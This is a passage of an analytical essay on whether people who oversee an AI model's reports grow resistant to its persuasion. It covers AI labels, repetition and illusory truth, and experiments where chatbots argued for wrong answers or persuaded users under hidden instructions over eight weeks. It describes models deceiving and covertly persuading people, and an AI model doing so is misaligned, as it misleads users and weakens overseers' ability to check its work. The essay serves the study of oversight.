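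The AI label may still have a small effect. Gallegos and colleagues designed the experiment to detect a difference of three points between the AI and human labels. When they excluded people who had not believed the label, the estimated difference grew to 1.82 points and came close to statistical significance. Older participants responded less to messages labelled as AI-written than to those labelled as human-written, by about three points. Still, based on the confidence interval for the comparison with no label, the AI label probably removed no more than about a fifth of the average persuasive effect.

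The label may have failed because it identified the author but not a tactic, much as recognising an advertisement did not by itself change people's attitude to the brand. It also called the model an expert, which may have made the message more credible. Gallegos and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the messages relied on evidence and logic, which people may find convincing whoever wrote them. The researchers had also corrected factual errors in the messages, so participants who resisted because of the label would have been discounting checked information. Their lack of resistance was therefore not necessarily a failure of judgment.

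Other experiments have found that labels lower people's opinion of the source. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one in which people thought a source was less competent when they knew it was an AI, but their opinion of the advice and their intention to use it did not change. In another, people judged arguments less persuasive under an AI label than under a human one, especially when the label described the human as an expert. But a rating of persuasiveness is an opinion about the argument, and it may not match how much the argument changed the reader's mind.

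Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, measured both in the same people. Each of 24 participants, recruited through university channels, held four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot while wearing a virtual-reality headset that could record heart rate and pupil size. In every conversation, the chatbot argued against an opinion the participant held. In two of the four, it also received the physiological data and was instructed to infer the participant's state and adapt its tone. Participants learned about the chatbot's access to these data only after the second conversation.

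Participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness from 1 to 7. The average, adjusted for whether the chatbot received the data, was 2.84 after the first conversation and 3.24 after the second. It fell to 1.96 in the third conversation, just after the disclosure, and was 2.12 in the fourth. The estimated drop at the disclosure was 1.57 points. But how far participants' attitudes moved towards the chatbot's position did not differ between the two halves of the session (p = .99).

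The headset data show a similar contrast. Before the disclosure, participants found the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive when it received their data. Afterwards, the difference was 0.33 points and no longer statistically significant. Over the whole session, participants moved towards the chatbot's view in 53% of conversations with the data and 26% of those without. Wei and colleagues found no evidence that this advantage shrank after the disclosure, but a study of 24 people could easily miss a moderate reduction. One participant knew about the sensing but could not tell how the chatbot was using it, which would make its influence hard to correct for.

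The design cannot show that the disclosure caused the fall in ratings. The disclosure always came at the midpoint, because participants could not unlearn it, so the later conversations also followed more practice with the chatbot and covered different topics. Gradual tiredness is unlikely to explain the sudden drop, but only a comparison group that continued without a disclosure could rule out other effects of order. Such effects could also have hidden a real protective effect of the disclosure on attitudes, if participants became easier to persuade as the session went on.

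### Thinking less of a persuader and being moved less

These experiments suggest that an overseer's opinion of a model can fall without making the model less influential. Suppose the analyst rated the model's trustworthiness at 6 out of 7 in the first month and 4 after a year. The analyst may still approve 90 of every 100 correct claims and 60 of every 100 incorrect ones, as before. A staff survey would record growing scepticism even though d′ and c had not changed.

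The difference arises partly because people can dislike a source and still respond to its arguments. An analyst who calls the model's prose manipulative may have no account of the supplier's finances other than the one in the report. People can also find a source's arguments valid without changing their minds. One participant in the study by Wei and colleagues kept a strong opinion despite saying of the chatbot, "I actually thought the points it made were quite valid."

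A more direct measure is the compliance rate, the share of cases in which a person gives the answer the persuader argued for. Distrusting everything the model says also lowers this rate, so researchers would need to compare compliance when the model is right with compliance when it is wrong. Neither experiment allowed that comparison, because Gallegos and colleagues used checked messages on policy questions and Wei and colleagues had the chatbot dispute personal opinions. Both experiments also ended within a single session, so they could not show the effect of recognising the same tactic over months.

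## What repetition does to a message: evidence from advertising

After a month, the procurement analyst has seen the model's style of argument four hundred times. Advertising researchers have studied repetition since the early twentieth century, because advertisers pay for every showing and want to know when another one stops helping. They call the early stage, when repetition makes a message more effective, wear-in. Wear-out is the point after which further repetition makes it less effective. *An Empirical Investigation of Advertising Wearin and Wearout* (Blair) describes a long dispute between researchers who think an advertisement's power builds over many showings and others who think it declines. They can both be right, because an advertisement can become more effective over its early showings and less effective over later ones.

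### Why agreement rises and then falls

The usual explanation goes back to the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who thought that repetition has two effects at once. When people meet something new several times, they understand it better and feel more at ease with it, but they also get bored. Understanding grows quickly at first and then slows, because there is less left to learn, while boredom keeps building. The combined effect, plotted against the number of repetitions, is an inverted U.

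Suppose the first hearing of an argument raises agreement by 8 points, and each further hearing adds half as much as the one before (4, 2, 1 and 0.5). Boredom takes off 1.5 points at every hearing after the first. Agreement is then 8 points above its starting level after one hearing, 10.5 after two, 11 after three, 10.5 after four and 9.5 after five. It peaks at the third hearing because each later hearing adds less than boredom takes off.

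John Cacioppo and Richard Petty looked for this pattern in *Effects of Message Repetition and Position on Cognitive Response, Recall, and Persuasion* (1979). In their second experiment, 193 students listened over headphones to an argument for more university funding one, three or five times in a row. Some heard that tuition fees would stay the same, and others that fees would rise by $70 a quarter. The students rated their agreement and then listed what they had thought while listening.

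Students' agreement rose and then fell as they heard the message more times, whichever version they heard. Their counter-arguments fell and then rose, and their irrelevant thoughts kept increasing. The number of arguments they could recall had almost no relation to how much they agreed. *What Happens When Messages Are Repeated?*, a university summary of the experiment, suggests that by the fifth hearing the students were bored or felt pressured, and so looked for objections. The message was well argued and had not changed, so these late objections probably came more from irritation than from newly discovered flaws. An irritated overseer might likewise start rejecting good reports along with bad ones.

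Inattention explains only part of wear-out. *Advertising wearout* (Craig, Sternthal and Leavitt, 1976) found that very heavy repetition of printed advertisements made people worse at recalling the brand names, but this decline disappeared when the researchers controlled for inattention and for annoyance at the repetition. *Television commercial wearout* (Calder and Sternthal, 1980), however, found that viewers came to think less of repeated commercials and the products in them, even when the researchers tried to hold their attention. Making overseers concentrate might therefore help them remember a model's reports without keeping their opinion of the reports from falling.

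### Three exposures or ten

In *Advertising Repetition* (2015), Schmidt and Eisend pooled many experiments to find out when wear-out begins. Attitudes were most favourable after about ten exposures, and recall rose in a straight line until at least the eighth. Many single studies, including Cacioppo and Petty's, instead found a peak at about three. In *Predicting the Effectiveness of Different Strategies of Advertising Variation* (1990), Schumann, Petty and Clemons mention a common belief among advertisers that three exposures are best.

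The difference may come partly from how researchers spaced the exposures. Cacioppo and Petty's students heard the same message again immediately, which left no time for boredom to wear off. Zuidgeest, in *Want to get your brand 'on top of mind'?*, a trade article about the meta-analysis, reports that repetition improved attitudes to a brand more when exposures were spaced apart. Involvement also mattered, because people who care about a purchase take in the message quickly and then get bored, while people who care little need more exposures. The students were presumably involved, since the argument they heard was about their own university.

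Such changes can move the peak a long way. In the invented example, the peak moves from the third hearing to the tenth if each hearing adds four fifths as much as the one before, rather than half, and boredom subtracts 1 point rather than 1.5.

Cacioppo and Petty compared only one, three and five hearings, so they could not have distinguished a peak at three from a peak at two or four. The figure of ten summarizes studies with different products and audiences, and may describe few of them well. The analyst reads a tenth report on the first morning, so neither number is much help in predicting when a model's style will wear out.

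### Changing the look or changing the argument

Advertisers try to delay wear-out by varying their advertisements. Schumann and colleagues describe a 1969 experiment in which viewers had to press a foot pedal to keep a television picture clear. The researchers took frequent pressing as a sign of interest. Interest dropped rapidly over six showings of one commercial, but not significantly over six different commercials for the same product.

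Schumann and colleagues tested what kind of variation works, and for whom. They showed students short programme segments separated by advertisements, several of which were for an invented pen. To make the pen matter to some of the students, they offered them a free pen of their choice and told them the advertised one would soon be on sale in their city. They let the others choose a different gift and told them the pen would be sold only on the East Coast.

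In the first experiment, with 294 students, the advertisements had different endorsers, typefaces and layouts but made the same six arguments. In the second, with 200 students, the advertisements looked the same but each gave a different pair of strong arguments. The table shows how varying the advertisements, rather than repeating a single one, affected how much students liked the pen.

| What varied | Exposures | Pen mattered to the student | Pen did not matter |
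|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 4 | No clear effect | Liked more |
| Appearance | 8 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Arguments | 3 | Liked more | No clear effect |
| Arguments | 5 | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Students with no interest in the pen liked it as much after four varied advertisements as after a single showing, but liked it less after four identical ones. Interested students responded to new arguments instead. The evidence for this second effect is weaker, because the difference in how much they liked the pen after three exposures was not statistically significant (p < .09). Their opinions of the advertising campaign differed more clearly.

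A model's reports are most like the advertisements in the second experiment, because their layout stays the same while their arguments change. An analyst who cares about the outcome may therefore stay receptive for longer than someone who sees one advertisement repeatedly. For an analyst who skims, a model update could work like a new endorser and typeface, making the reports feel fresh even if the reasoning is no better.

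Schumann and colleagues suggest why changes of appearance stopped helping by the eighth exposure. Every advertisement showed someone from a particular occupation endorsing the pen, and students may have tired of that theme. The analyst could similarly tire of the half-sentence that dismisses the main objection in every supplier report, however much the suppliers differ.

### When repetition helps people judge an argument

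Whether overseers like a report matters less than whether they can tell a good case from a bad one. In *The Effects of Personal Relevance and Repetition on Persuasive Processing* (2004), Claypool, Mackie and colleagues played students a message in favour of a compulsory exam before graduation. The message contained either strong or weak arguments, and students heard it once or three times. Some believed their own university was considering the exam, while others believed local high school students had recorded the message for a psychology experiment.

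When the issue mattered to them, students who heard the message once were about as persuaded by weak arguments as by strong ones. After three hearings, strong arguments persuaded them much more. Students with little at stake were more persuaded by strong arguments after one hearing, but after three the difference was no longer significant.

A second experiment made the repetition less obvious by first playing the message in the background while students read something else. Repetition again made students with little at stake less sensitive to the quality of the arguments. It did not significantly help the others, perhaps because they already distinguished well between strong and weak arguments after reading the message once.

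Moons, Mackie and Garcia-Marques (2009) found a similar split with single arguments in *The Impact of Repetition-Induced Familiarity on Agreement With Weak and Strong Arguments*, where 39 students rated their agreement from 1 to 7. Students who thought the examination concerned a distant university agreed more with arguments they had seen before (4.57) than with new ones (3.78), and the increase was as large for weak arguments as for strong ones. Students who expected the examination to affect them agreed more with strong arguments they had seen before (5.17) than with new ones (4.32), but repetition did not increase their agreement with weak arguments (3.20 against 3.34).

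These experiments were small, and a strong argument can still be false, as when a supplier report makes an excellent case from a figure that the model invented. Even so, the results suggest that the same amount of exposure could make one overseer more discerning and another less so, depending on how much each cares about the decision.

### Why a repeated claim seems truer

Repetition also makes people judge plain factual claims to be truer, which is called the illusory truth effect. The main explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), after a correction for the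 larger effects that small studies tend to report.

The effect was no smaller when the second version expressed the same idea in different words. It also did not differ significantly between true and false statements, which suggests that repetition shifts the criterion, c, rather than sensitivity, d′. Suppose an overseer accepts 69% of true claims and 31% of false ones when they are new. If repetition makes every claim seem more credible by 0.37 standard deviations, the overseer accepts 81% of the true claims and 45% of the false ones. Sensitivity stays at 1.0, while the criterion falls from 0 to about −0.4.

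What people did when they first met a statement made a large difference:

| First encounter with the statement | Effect of repetition on truth rating | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Only read or heard it | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 |
| Did an unrelated task with it | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 |
| Judged whether it was true | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 |
| Saw a sign that it was false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 |

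General warnings that some statements were false made no significant difference. But when people learned after the first round that a particular statement was false, they later rated it well below new statements (−1.12), though this estimate comes from only seven results.

Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, tested whether people discount claims from a source that has a reason to persuade them. They showed 527 adults recruited online 60 claims about invented brands, labelling some as advertising and others as findings from scientific studies. Participants then rated the truth of these claims and 60 new ones. They rated the repeated claims as truer, and the advertising label made no significant difference. It also did not matter whether advertising made up 20% or 60% of what they had read.

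In a second experiment, 519 people judged the truth of each claim at the first reading. Repetition then had no significant effect, and claims from advertising received slightly lower ratings than other repeated claims. Bell and colleagues think people may have stored a mental note of "true" or "false" with each claim and sometimes retrieved it later. Such notes may not last, because in an earlier experiment the illusory truth effect came back when the test took place a week later.

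Most of the increase in belief from repetition comes early. EBSCO's encyclopedia entry *Illusory truth effect* describes a study with up to 27 repetitions in which the second encounter produced the largest gain and later ones added little. Bell and colleagues point out that very heavy repetition of one advertising message may eventually reverse the effect, because people come to see the repetition as an attempt to persuade them.

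People also differ in how strongly repetition affects their beliefs. *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time* (De keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues, 2025) found that these differences were stable across five sessions over 33 days, in which 543 people made 108,600 truth judgments. Two analysts with the same workload might therefore differ considerably in how readily they come to believe repeated claims.

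### From a repeated message to a repeated style

An advertisement repeats a message, but a model mostly repeats a style, so the benefits of early repetition should carry over only in part. Reading about a steel mill does not help the analyst understand a catering firm's accounts. The analyst does learn the layout and stock phrases, but probably within days. Cacioppo and Petty's students could also build up objections to one fixed argument. The analyst sees a new argument each time, and so can prepare only general objections, such as that the model never properly answers the main criticism.

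Boredom is more likely to carry over, since a recurring form can be tedious even when the content is new. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* (2026) contrasts two lines of research on repeated images. Ratings tend to fall when people judge continuously, and to rise when people see the images first and judge them later. Overseers judge continuously, so their routine may add to the boredom. But findings about images may not hold for reports, and a bored overseer may approve reports without reading them properly instead of marking them down.

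The illusory truth effect should apply to any claim that a model repeats from one report to the next. Suppose the model often writes that two-week delivery delays are normal in the trade. An analyst who lets this pass in several reports may come to believe it, even if the wording varies and nobody has checked it. The model could also gain credibility. *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) found in a series of experiments that repeating a statement makes people trust both the statement and its source more.

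It is less clear whether a familiar style makes a new claim seem truer. Moons and colleagues cite earlier work in which people found a statement about the Statue of Liberty more believable if they had already seen just the words "Statue of Liberty", so a partial match can evidently be enough. But Ye and colleagues discuss a theory in which repetition increases belief only if the meaning stays consistent, and a shared style would not meet that condition. These experiments repeated words and ideas, not a style, so they cannot settle the question.

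The analyst is also paid to reach a verdict on every report, whereas a television viewer can ignore a commercial. Having to judge, as participants did in Bell and colleagues' second experiment, should give some protection against repeated falsehoods, at least for a few days. But those participants judged every claim separately, and an analyst with twenty reports to approve may judge each report as a whole, reading most of its claims without judging them. A salaried analyst may also have little stake in which supplier wins, in which case the experiments on argument strength suggest that repetition will make weak arguments more persuasive.

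## Whether AI persuasion weakens over repeated encounters

In most of the advertising experiments, people encountered the same message repeatedly. In a few recent experiments, people dealt with the same AI persuader several times and got a new argument each time, which is closer to the procurement analyst's situation. In one, two AI models became less persuasive over the course of ten quiz questions, while human persuaders did not. That experiment lasted only about half an hour, and its results don't make clear whether people became more discerning or just more suspicious.

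### Ten quiz questions with the same persuader

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues gave 888 Americans recruited online a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Of these, 354 discussed every question with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, 354 did so with another person, and 180 worked alone. For each question, the AI or human persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer, so quiz takers got both good and bad advice from the same source. The most accurate quiz takers and the most persuasive humans won bonuses of £10.

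Some questions tested general knowledge, and some asked for short-term forecasts, such as whether a share price would rise. Others paired a true answer with an invented one, such as whether the Incan or the "Shiamesh" civilisation had lacked a written language. Each chat lasted two to three minutes. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and that its advice might not help.

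In a follow-up experiment, 374 people took a similar quiz with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model. Questions about finance and conspiracy theories replaced the forecasts. The researchers compared DeepSeek with the human persuaders from the Claude experiment rather than recruiting new ones.

In 67.5% of cases, quiz takers gave the answer Claude argued for, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. People working alone got 70% of the questions right, while people advised by Claude got 82% right when it argued for the right answer and 55% when it argued for the wrong one.

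*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants, including the Claude quiz, and found no significant overall difference in persuasiveness between models and people. Claude's lead over humans is therefore not typical of AI persuasion. Results varied widely between studies, so a model's starting advantage probably depends on the task and the model.

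Claude's lead over human persuaders also shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 points and fell by about 1.0 point with each further question, which would leave about 4 points at question ten. DeepSeek's lead started at about 7 points and fell by 0.8 points per question, enough to erase it by the end. Human persuaders were as effective at the end as at the start.

The table separates right and wrong answers. DeepSeek's average rates cover only the question types that both experiments used.

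| Persuader | Average compliance, right answer | Average compliance, wrong answer | Change per question, right answer | Change per question, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | −0.45 points | −1.58 points |
| DeepSeek v3 | 91.9% | 34.7% | −0.43 points | −1.29 points |
| Humans | 85.1% | 35.4% | +0.24 points | −0.03 points |

Liu and colleagues planned the comparison between Claude and humans in advance, but their analysis of question order was exploratory. Researchers who try many unplanned analyses will find some patterns by chance. The decline appeared with two models and two groups of people, so chance is a less likely explanation, but nobody has yet repeated the experiment specifically to test for the decline.

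Quiz takers learned the correct answers only in the debriefing at the end, and Liu and colleagues describe no feedback between questions. Any resistance must therefore have come from what people already knew or what they noticed in the chats.

### More discerning or more suspicious

Compliance with Claude's wrong answers clearly fell (p < .001). Compliance with its right answers also fell, but the change was not statistically significant (p = .108), and the reported p-value is compatible with anything from a slight rise to a fall of about 1.0 point per question. These results suggest selective discounting of wrong answers but don't establish it.

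Comparing the two slopes in percentage points also exaggerates the difference between them. Nearly everyone accepted the right answers, and a given increase in suspicion lowers an acceptance rate less when the rate is near 100% than when it is near 50%.

Sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c) avoid this problem. Liu and colleagues report neither, but their averages and slopes give rough estimates if we treat each average as the value halfway through the quiz. On that assumption, compliance with Claude's wrong answers falls from 52.8% at the first question to 38.6% at the tenth, and compliance with its right answers falls from 90.6% to 86.6%. At the first question, d′ = z(0.906) − z(0.528) = 1.32 − 0.07 = 1.25.

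The table below repeats this calculation with three possible slopes for right answers. The figures are estimates from the published results, not findings of the study.

| Assumed change in compliance with right answers | d′, question 1 | d′, question 10 | c, question 1 | c, question 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 1.50 | −0.64 | −0.46 |
| −0.45 points per question, as reported | 1.25 | 1.40 | −0.69 | −0.41 |
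| −1.0 point per question | 1.41 | 1.29 | −0.78 | −0.35 |

Quiz takers became more suspicious of Claude whichever slope is correct, because the criterion rises in every row. But the criterion stays below zero, so they were still inclined to accept Claude's answers at the end.

It is unclear whether they also became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their d′ rose by about a third if compliance with right answers stayed flat, but dropped slightly if that compliance fell by 1.0 point per question. Had d′ stayed at 1.25 throughout, compliance with right answers would have fallen by about 0.8 points per question, which is well within the range the data allow. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the decline was selective discounting and how much was blanket distrust.

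The estimates have other weaknesses. They assume that compliance changed linearly and treat the quiz takers as one average person, although individual compliance with Claude ranged from 10% to 100%. Quiz takers also used their own knowledge, so people who ignored the persuader and answered as well as those working alone would still have a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of 0.

Whether this change helps an overseer depends on how often the model is wrong. Claude argued for the wrong answer half the time. With the reported slopes, quiz takers' accuracy would have risen from about 69% at the first question to 74% at the tenth. The analyst's model is wrong in only one report in ten. If the analyst's responses to right and wrong reports changed by the same amounts, accuracy would fall from about 86% to 84%, because the extra rejections of sound reports would outnumber the extra errors caught.

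### Did people recognise a style?

Liu and colleagues suggest that quiz takers may have become familiar with the models' persuasive style and resisted it. They tested this idea by measuring how repetitive the persuaders were.

Repeated vocabulary does not explain the decline. Variety of vocabulary, measured as the share of different words in a text, stayed stable over the quiz for Claude and for humans, and fell slightly for DeepSeek. On average, 43.4% of the words in human persuaders' messages had already appeared in earlier messages to the same quiz taker, compared with 44.5% for Claude and 49.7% for DeepSeek. The share of repeated words rose faster over the quiz for humans than for either model. If repeated words caused resistance, human persuaders should have lost influence too.

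Repetition of sentence patterns and rhetoric fits the results better. The researchers asked a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to list the repetitive features in each persuader's messages. It listed an average of 3.1 features for humans, 5.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5.7 for DeepSeek. Liu and colleagues connect this repetition with research on persuasion knowledge.

The difference may partly reflect length. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and DeepSeek 51, while humans wrote only 14, so the models produced much more text in which to find a pattern. The result shows that another model could detect the models' persuasive signatures, but not that quiz takers noticed them. The researchers didn't report whether quiz takers who met a more repetitive persuader became resistant faster.

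Confident wording was part of that signature. Both models used fewer hedges than humans and more words such as "absolutely", "completely" and "totally". In one published chat, Claude had to argue that Charles Darwin did not sail on the *Beagle*. It said his ship was the *Endeavour* and claimed to remember studying this in a history of science class.

Quiz takers complied more with persuaders who used more maximizers. Claude's greater use of them statistically accounted for about 1.5 points of its roughly 8-point lead over humans. The researchers counted these words but did not vary them experimentally, so some other feature of Claude's writing may explain the link. DeepSeek used maximizers even more often than Claude but was less persuasive.

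A confident style could make a model more persuasive at first but less persuasive later. Liu and colleagues point out that confidence may backfire when people know the answer is wrong. For example, a quiz taker who remembers that Darwin sailed on the *Beagle* has more reason to distrust an adviser who confidently names another ship than one who suggests it hesitantly.

### Did people catch the model being wrong?

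The researchers looked for moments when quiz takers probably knew that the persuader was wrong, counting cases in which someone remained at least 80% confident in the right answer after hearing an argument for the wrong one. After such an experience, compliance fell from 72.6% to 60.5% with Claude and from 67.0% to 57.4% with DeepSeek. It hardly changed with human persuaders (60.0% and 59.1%).

Some of this drop may have occurred because people who confidently reject one wrong answer probably know more than others, and so resist more wrong answers later. But greater knowledge should also have lowered compliance with human persuaders, and it did not. The evidence therefore better supports the explanation that people caught the model in an error than the explanation that they recognised its style, although both could contribute.

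The researchers did not separate this drop by whether the answers were right or wrong. Quiz takers who caught Claude in an error may have started checking its claims more carefully, or they may have started rejecting its advice even when it was good.

It is also unclear why a caught error reduced the models' persuasiveness so much more than it reduced humans'. People may think that an AI's past mistakes predict its next answer better than a person's do. But 51% of the quiz takers with a human persuader wrongly believed they had an AI, and they were not significantly less persuaded over time when that person argued for wrong answers. Liu and colleagues take this as tentative evidence that the way the models communicated mattered more than the belief that they were AIs. The comparison involved too few people to settle the question.

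An analyst would rarely catch an error in a report on an unfamiliar trade, so any resistance to the AI's persuasion there would have to carry over from errors the analyst caught in other reports.

### Tiredness, novelty and a weakening persuader

Quiz takers may have become tired. The models' messages were longer and harder to read than the humans', so people might have stopped reading them by the later questions and answered from their own knowledge.

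This should have reduced compliance with right and wrong answers by similar amounts. People working alone chose the right answer about 70% of the time and the wrong one about 30%. For compliance with Claude's wrong answers to fall from 53% to 39%, quiz takers would have had to move about three fifths of the way towards the answers they would have given alone. The same shift would have lowered compliance with right answers by about 1.4 points per question, a larger drop than is consistent with the data. Tiredness may have contributed, but it cannot easily explain the whole decline.

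Fading novelty faces a similar objection. A chatbot's quick and detailed replies might impress people at first and then seem ordinary, but that change should weaken its good arguments as well as its bad ones. One might also expect novelty to fade mostly within the first few questions, but Liu and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results, which would not show this.

The models' arguments may have changed during the quiz, as well as people's responses to them. Each model kept the whole conversation in memory, and models can follow instructions less reliably as a conversation grows longer. If the models argued less well for wrong answers towards the end of the quiz, the same decline would appear even if people had learned nothing.

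Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found evidence that AI persuasion weakens over repeated encounters in a series of experiments with five conversations per person. When they told a model to argue for a wrong answer, it conceded in 1.9% of first conversations and 13.3% of fifth ones. When participants had initially disagreed with the model, it persuaded them in 71% of cases if it kept to its position and 8% if it conceded. If conceding caused that difference, the rise in concessions would by itself lower compliance with wrong answers by about 7 percentage points over five conversations. The measured decline in compliance for Claude was about 6 points over five questions.

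This doesn't show that the same thing happened in the quiz. Nearly half of the concessions were about one sourdough starter puzzle, where the wrong answer was hard to defend. Some participants may also have argued so well that they would have kept their answers even if the model hadn't conceded. The conceding model was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from 2025, and its successor GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations. But Liu and colleagues do not report how often Claude or DeepSeek conceded, so weaker arguments remain a possible cause of the decline.

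### Five conversations without growing resistance

Jones and colleagues found no decline in one of their experiments, which resembled the quiz. They gave 128 psychology students 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then had each student discuss five of them with GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it always opposed the student's original answer. As in the quiz, nobody told the students whether the advice had been right.

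Students did not become systematically more or less likely to adopt the model's answer over the conversations in any group. In the fifth conversation, they adopted it 90% of the time if the model had been right in all four earlier conversations, 88% if it had been right in half of them, and 89% if it had been wrong in all four.

Question difficulty probably explains much of the difference from the quiz. The students answered only 49% correctly on their own, no better than guessing, while Liu and colleagues' participants answered 70% correctly. The students were therefore less likely to catch the model's errors. The fifth conversation was also about a question on which they had felt especially unsure.

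The experiment could also have missed a small decline. In the quiz, compliance with Claude fell by about 1.0 point per question, or about 4 points from the first question to the fifth. With 35 to 50 students in each group, Jones and colleagues could not have reliably detected a change of that size.

In a further experiment, the researchers chose a fifth question that participants had answered correctly and with high confidence, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. Without feedback, the model persuaded 48% of participants when it had been wrong on all the earlier questions and 38% when it had been right on all of them. The difference was not statistically significant, so a bad record did not reliably make the model less persuasive, even to people who had known the answer.

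However, when the students in the earlier experiment rated how often the adviser had been incorrect on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave an average of 3.0 to the one that was always right and 4.0 to the one that was always wrong. As in the virtual-reality study by Wei and colleagues, people's opinion of the AI changed without a matching change in its influence.

### Four weekly conversations

A half-hour session may be too short for people to learn a model's style, so studies that last weeks could be more informative. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) describes a data set from 770 Italian adults who had one conversation a week for four weeks in spring 2025. Each participant talked to the same model about the same topic every week. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek v3 and a Mistral model, and the topics were climate change, health misinformation and anxiety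 about mathematics.

Participants began each conversation by explaining their view in at least 50 words, and then they and the model sent ten messages each. Afterwards, they rated how strongly they still held their initial view and how much the conversation had changed it. They also said how they would divide an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity.

Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) analysed the ratings in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* and found that convictions were stable. People who were highly convinced after the first conversation rarely became much less so, and a typical rating changed by about 10 points out of 100 from one week to the next. Ratings of opinion change varied more, and many were fairly high. People could evidently feel that a conversation had influenced them while holding their original view as strongly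 as before.

These results do not establish that participants grew more resistant to persuasion. Every participant talked to an AI, so there was no control group to show how views would have developed without those conversations. The researchers also asked about conviction only after each conversation, never before the first. If the first conversation had a large effect and the next three had none, convictions would look just as stable as if none of the four had persuaded anyone.

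The conversations differed from a plain test of persuasion too. The researchers gave the models hidden instructions to point out fallacies in the participant's opening argument and stay on topic, but no particular position to argue for. The chat page also encouraged participants to ask for details, tell the model it was wrong or question its certainty. An office could train its overseers to challenge a model in this way, but because of these prompts, we can't tell what people would have learned unaided.

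Of the 2,644 people who registered, only 814 completed all four conversations, and the researchers kept 770 of them after checking the data. People who disliked arguing with a chatbot were presumably more likely to drop out, so those who stayed may have been unusually patient with it or interested in it.

The study is more useful as evidence of lasting differences between people. The measured factors, such as personality and the emotional tone of the conversation, explained about 17% of the variation in reported opinion change. Accounting for each person's typical level of change raised this to 55%. Trust in language models was the strongest predictor, with people who trusted them more reporting more change.

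Carrillo and colleagues measured who felt influenced by models, and people can be wrong about what has changed their minds. Their evidence therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that models persuade only psychologically susceptible people.

Such studies would still have problems even with a comparison group. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) describes an experiment with AI avatars and environmentally friendly shopping that included people who had no conversation, but a technical fault left fewer usable records from the second of its three sessions. Persuasion also fades between sessions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an average effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 at a follow-up 5 to 10 months later. A small total effect after many sessions could therefore come from forgetting, even if every session was persuasive at the time.

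### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

The longest experiment came closest to ordinary use. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states. Participants spent the first four weeks using it for tasks such as planning trips and checking facts. The researchers then randomly assigned them to three groups for another eight weeks and paid them to have at least ten conversations a week.

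In the stealth group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the participant's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was to do this only when the subject fitted naturally, and at most once in a relevant conversation. The other two groups used the chatbot without these instructions. At the end, participants in one of these two groups each had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income with a separate chatbot inside a survey.

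Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect of the hidden persuasion. If participants had been hearing a steady stream of arguments, these results might suggest that they had learned to resist persuasion.

Participants encountered very few arguments. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to create more openings, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention. Over eight weeks, participants averaged three conversations that mentioned basic income if the chatbot was trying to persuade them to support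 it, and about two if it was trying to persuade them to oppose it.

The arguments were also brief. In a typical stealth conversation that mentioned basic income, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations among people who received the assigned argument, twice the overall figure but far below 0.36. The low number of encounters therefore explains part of the weak result, and the brevity of the arguments may explain much of the rest.

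The researchers also compared people by how many openings their earlier conversations would have given the chatbot. Over the eight weeks, the top third averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third 0.78, but the top third's attitudes shifted no more than the bottom third's. One more short mention may have made little difference, or people may have become harder to persuade after the first. There were too few mentions to distinguish these possibilities, so the result is not evidence of learned resistance.

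Participants came to trust the chatbot more as they used it, before the hidden persuasion began. During the first four weeks, average trust rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, and ratings of the experience rose from 3.75 to 3.90. Like the analyst, participants were using an ordinary assistant for tasks they had some reason to value. If the analyst's trust grows in the same way, it may counteract any resistance the analyst learns from the model's style. Hidden persuasion seemed to work slightly better on participants who trusted the chatbot, but the difference was not statistically significant.

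After only a few short arguments, the stealth group rated their chatbot as more biased and more intent on persuading them than users of the unmodified chatbot rated theirs, by about 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations respectively. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it just as much as the others did and sent it about as many messages.

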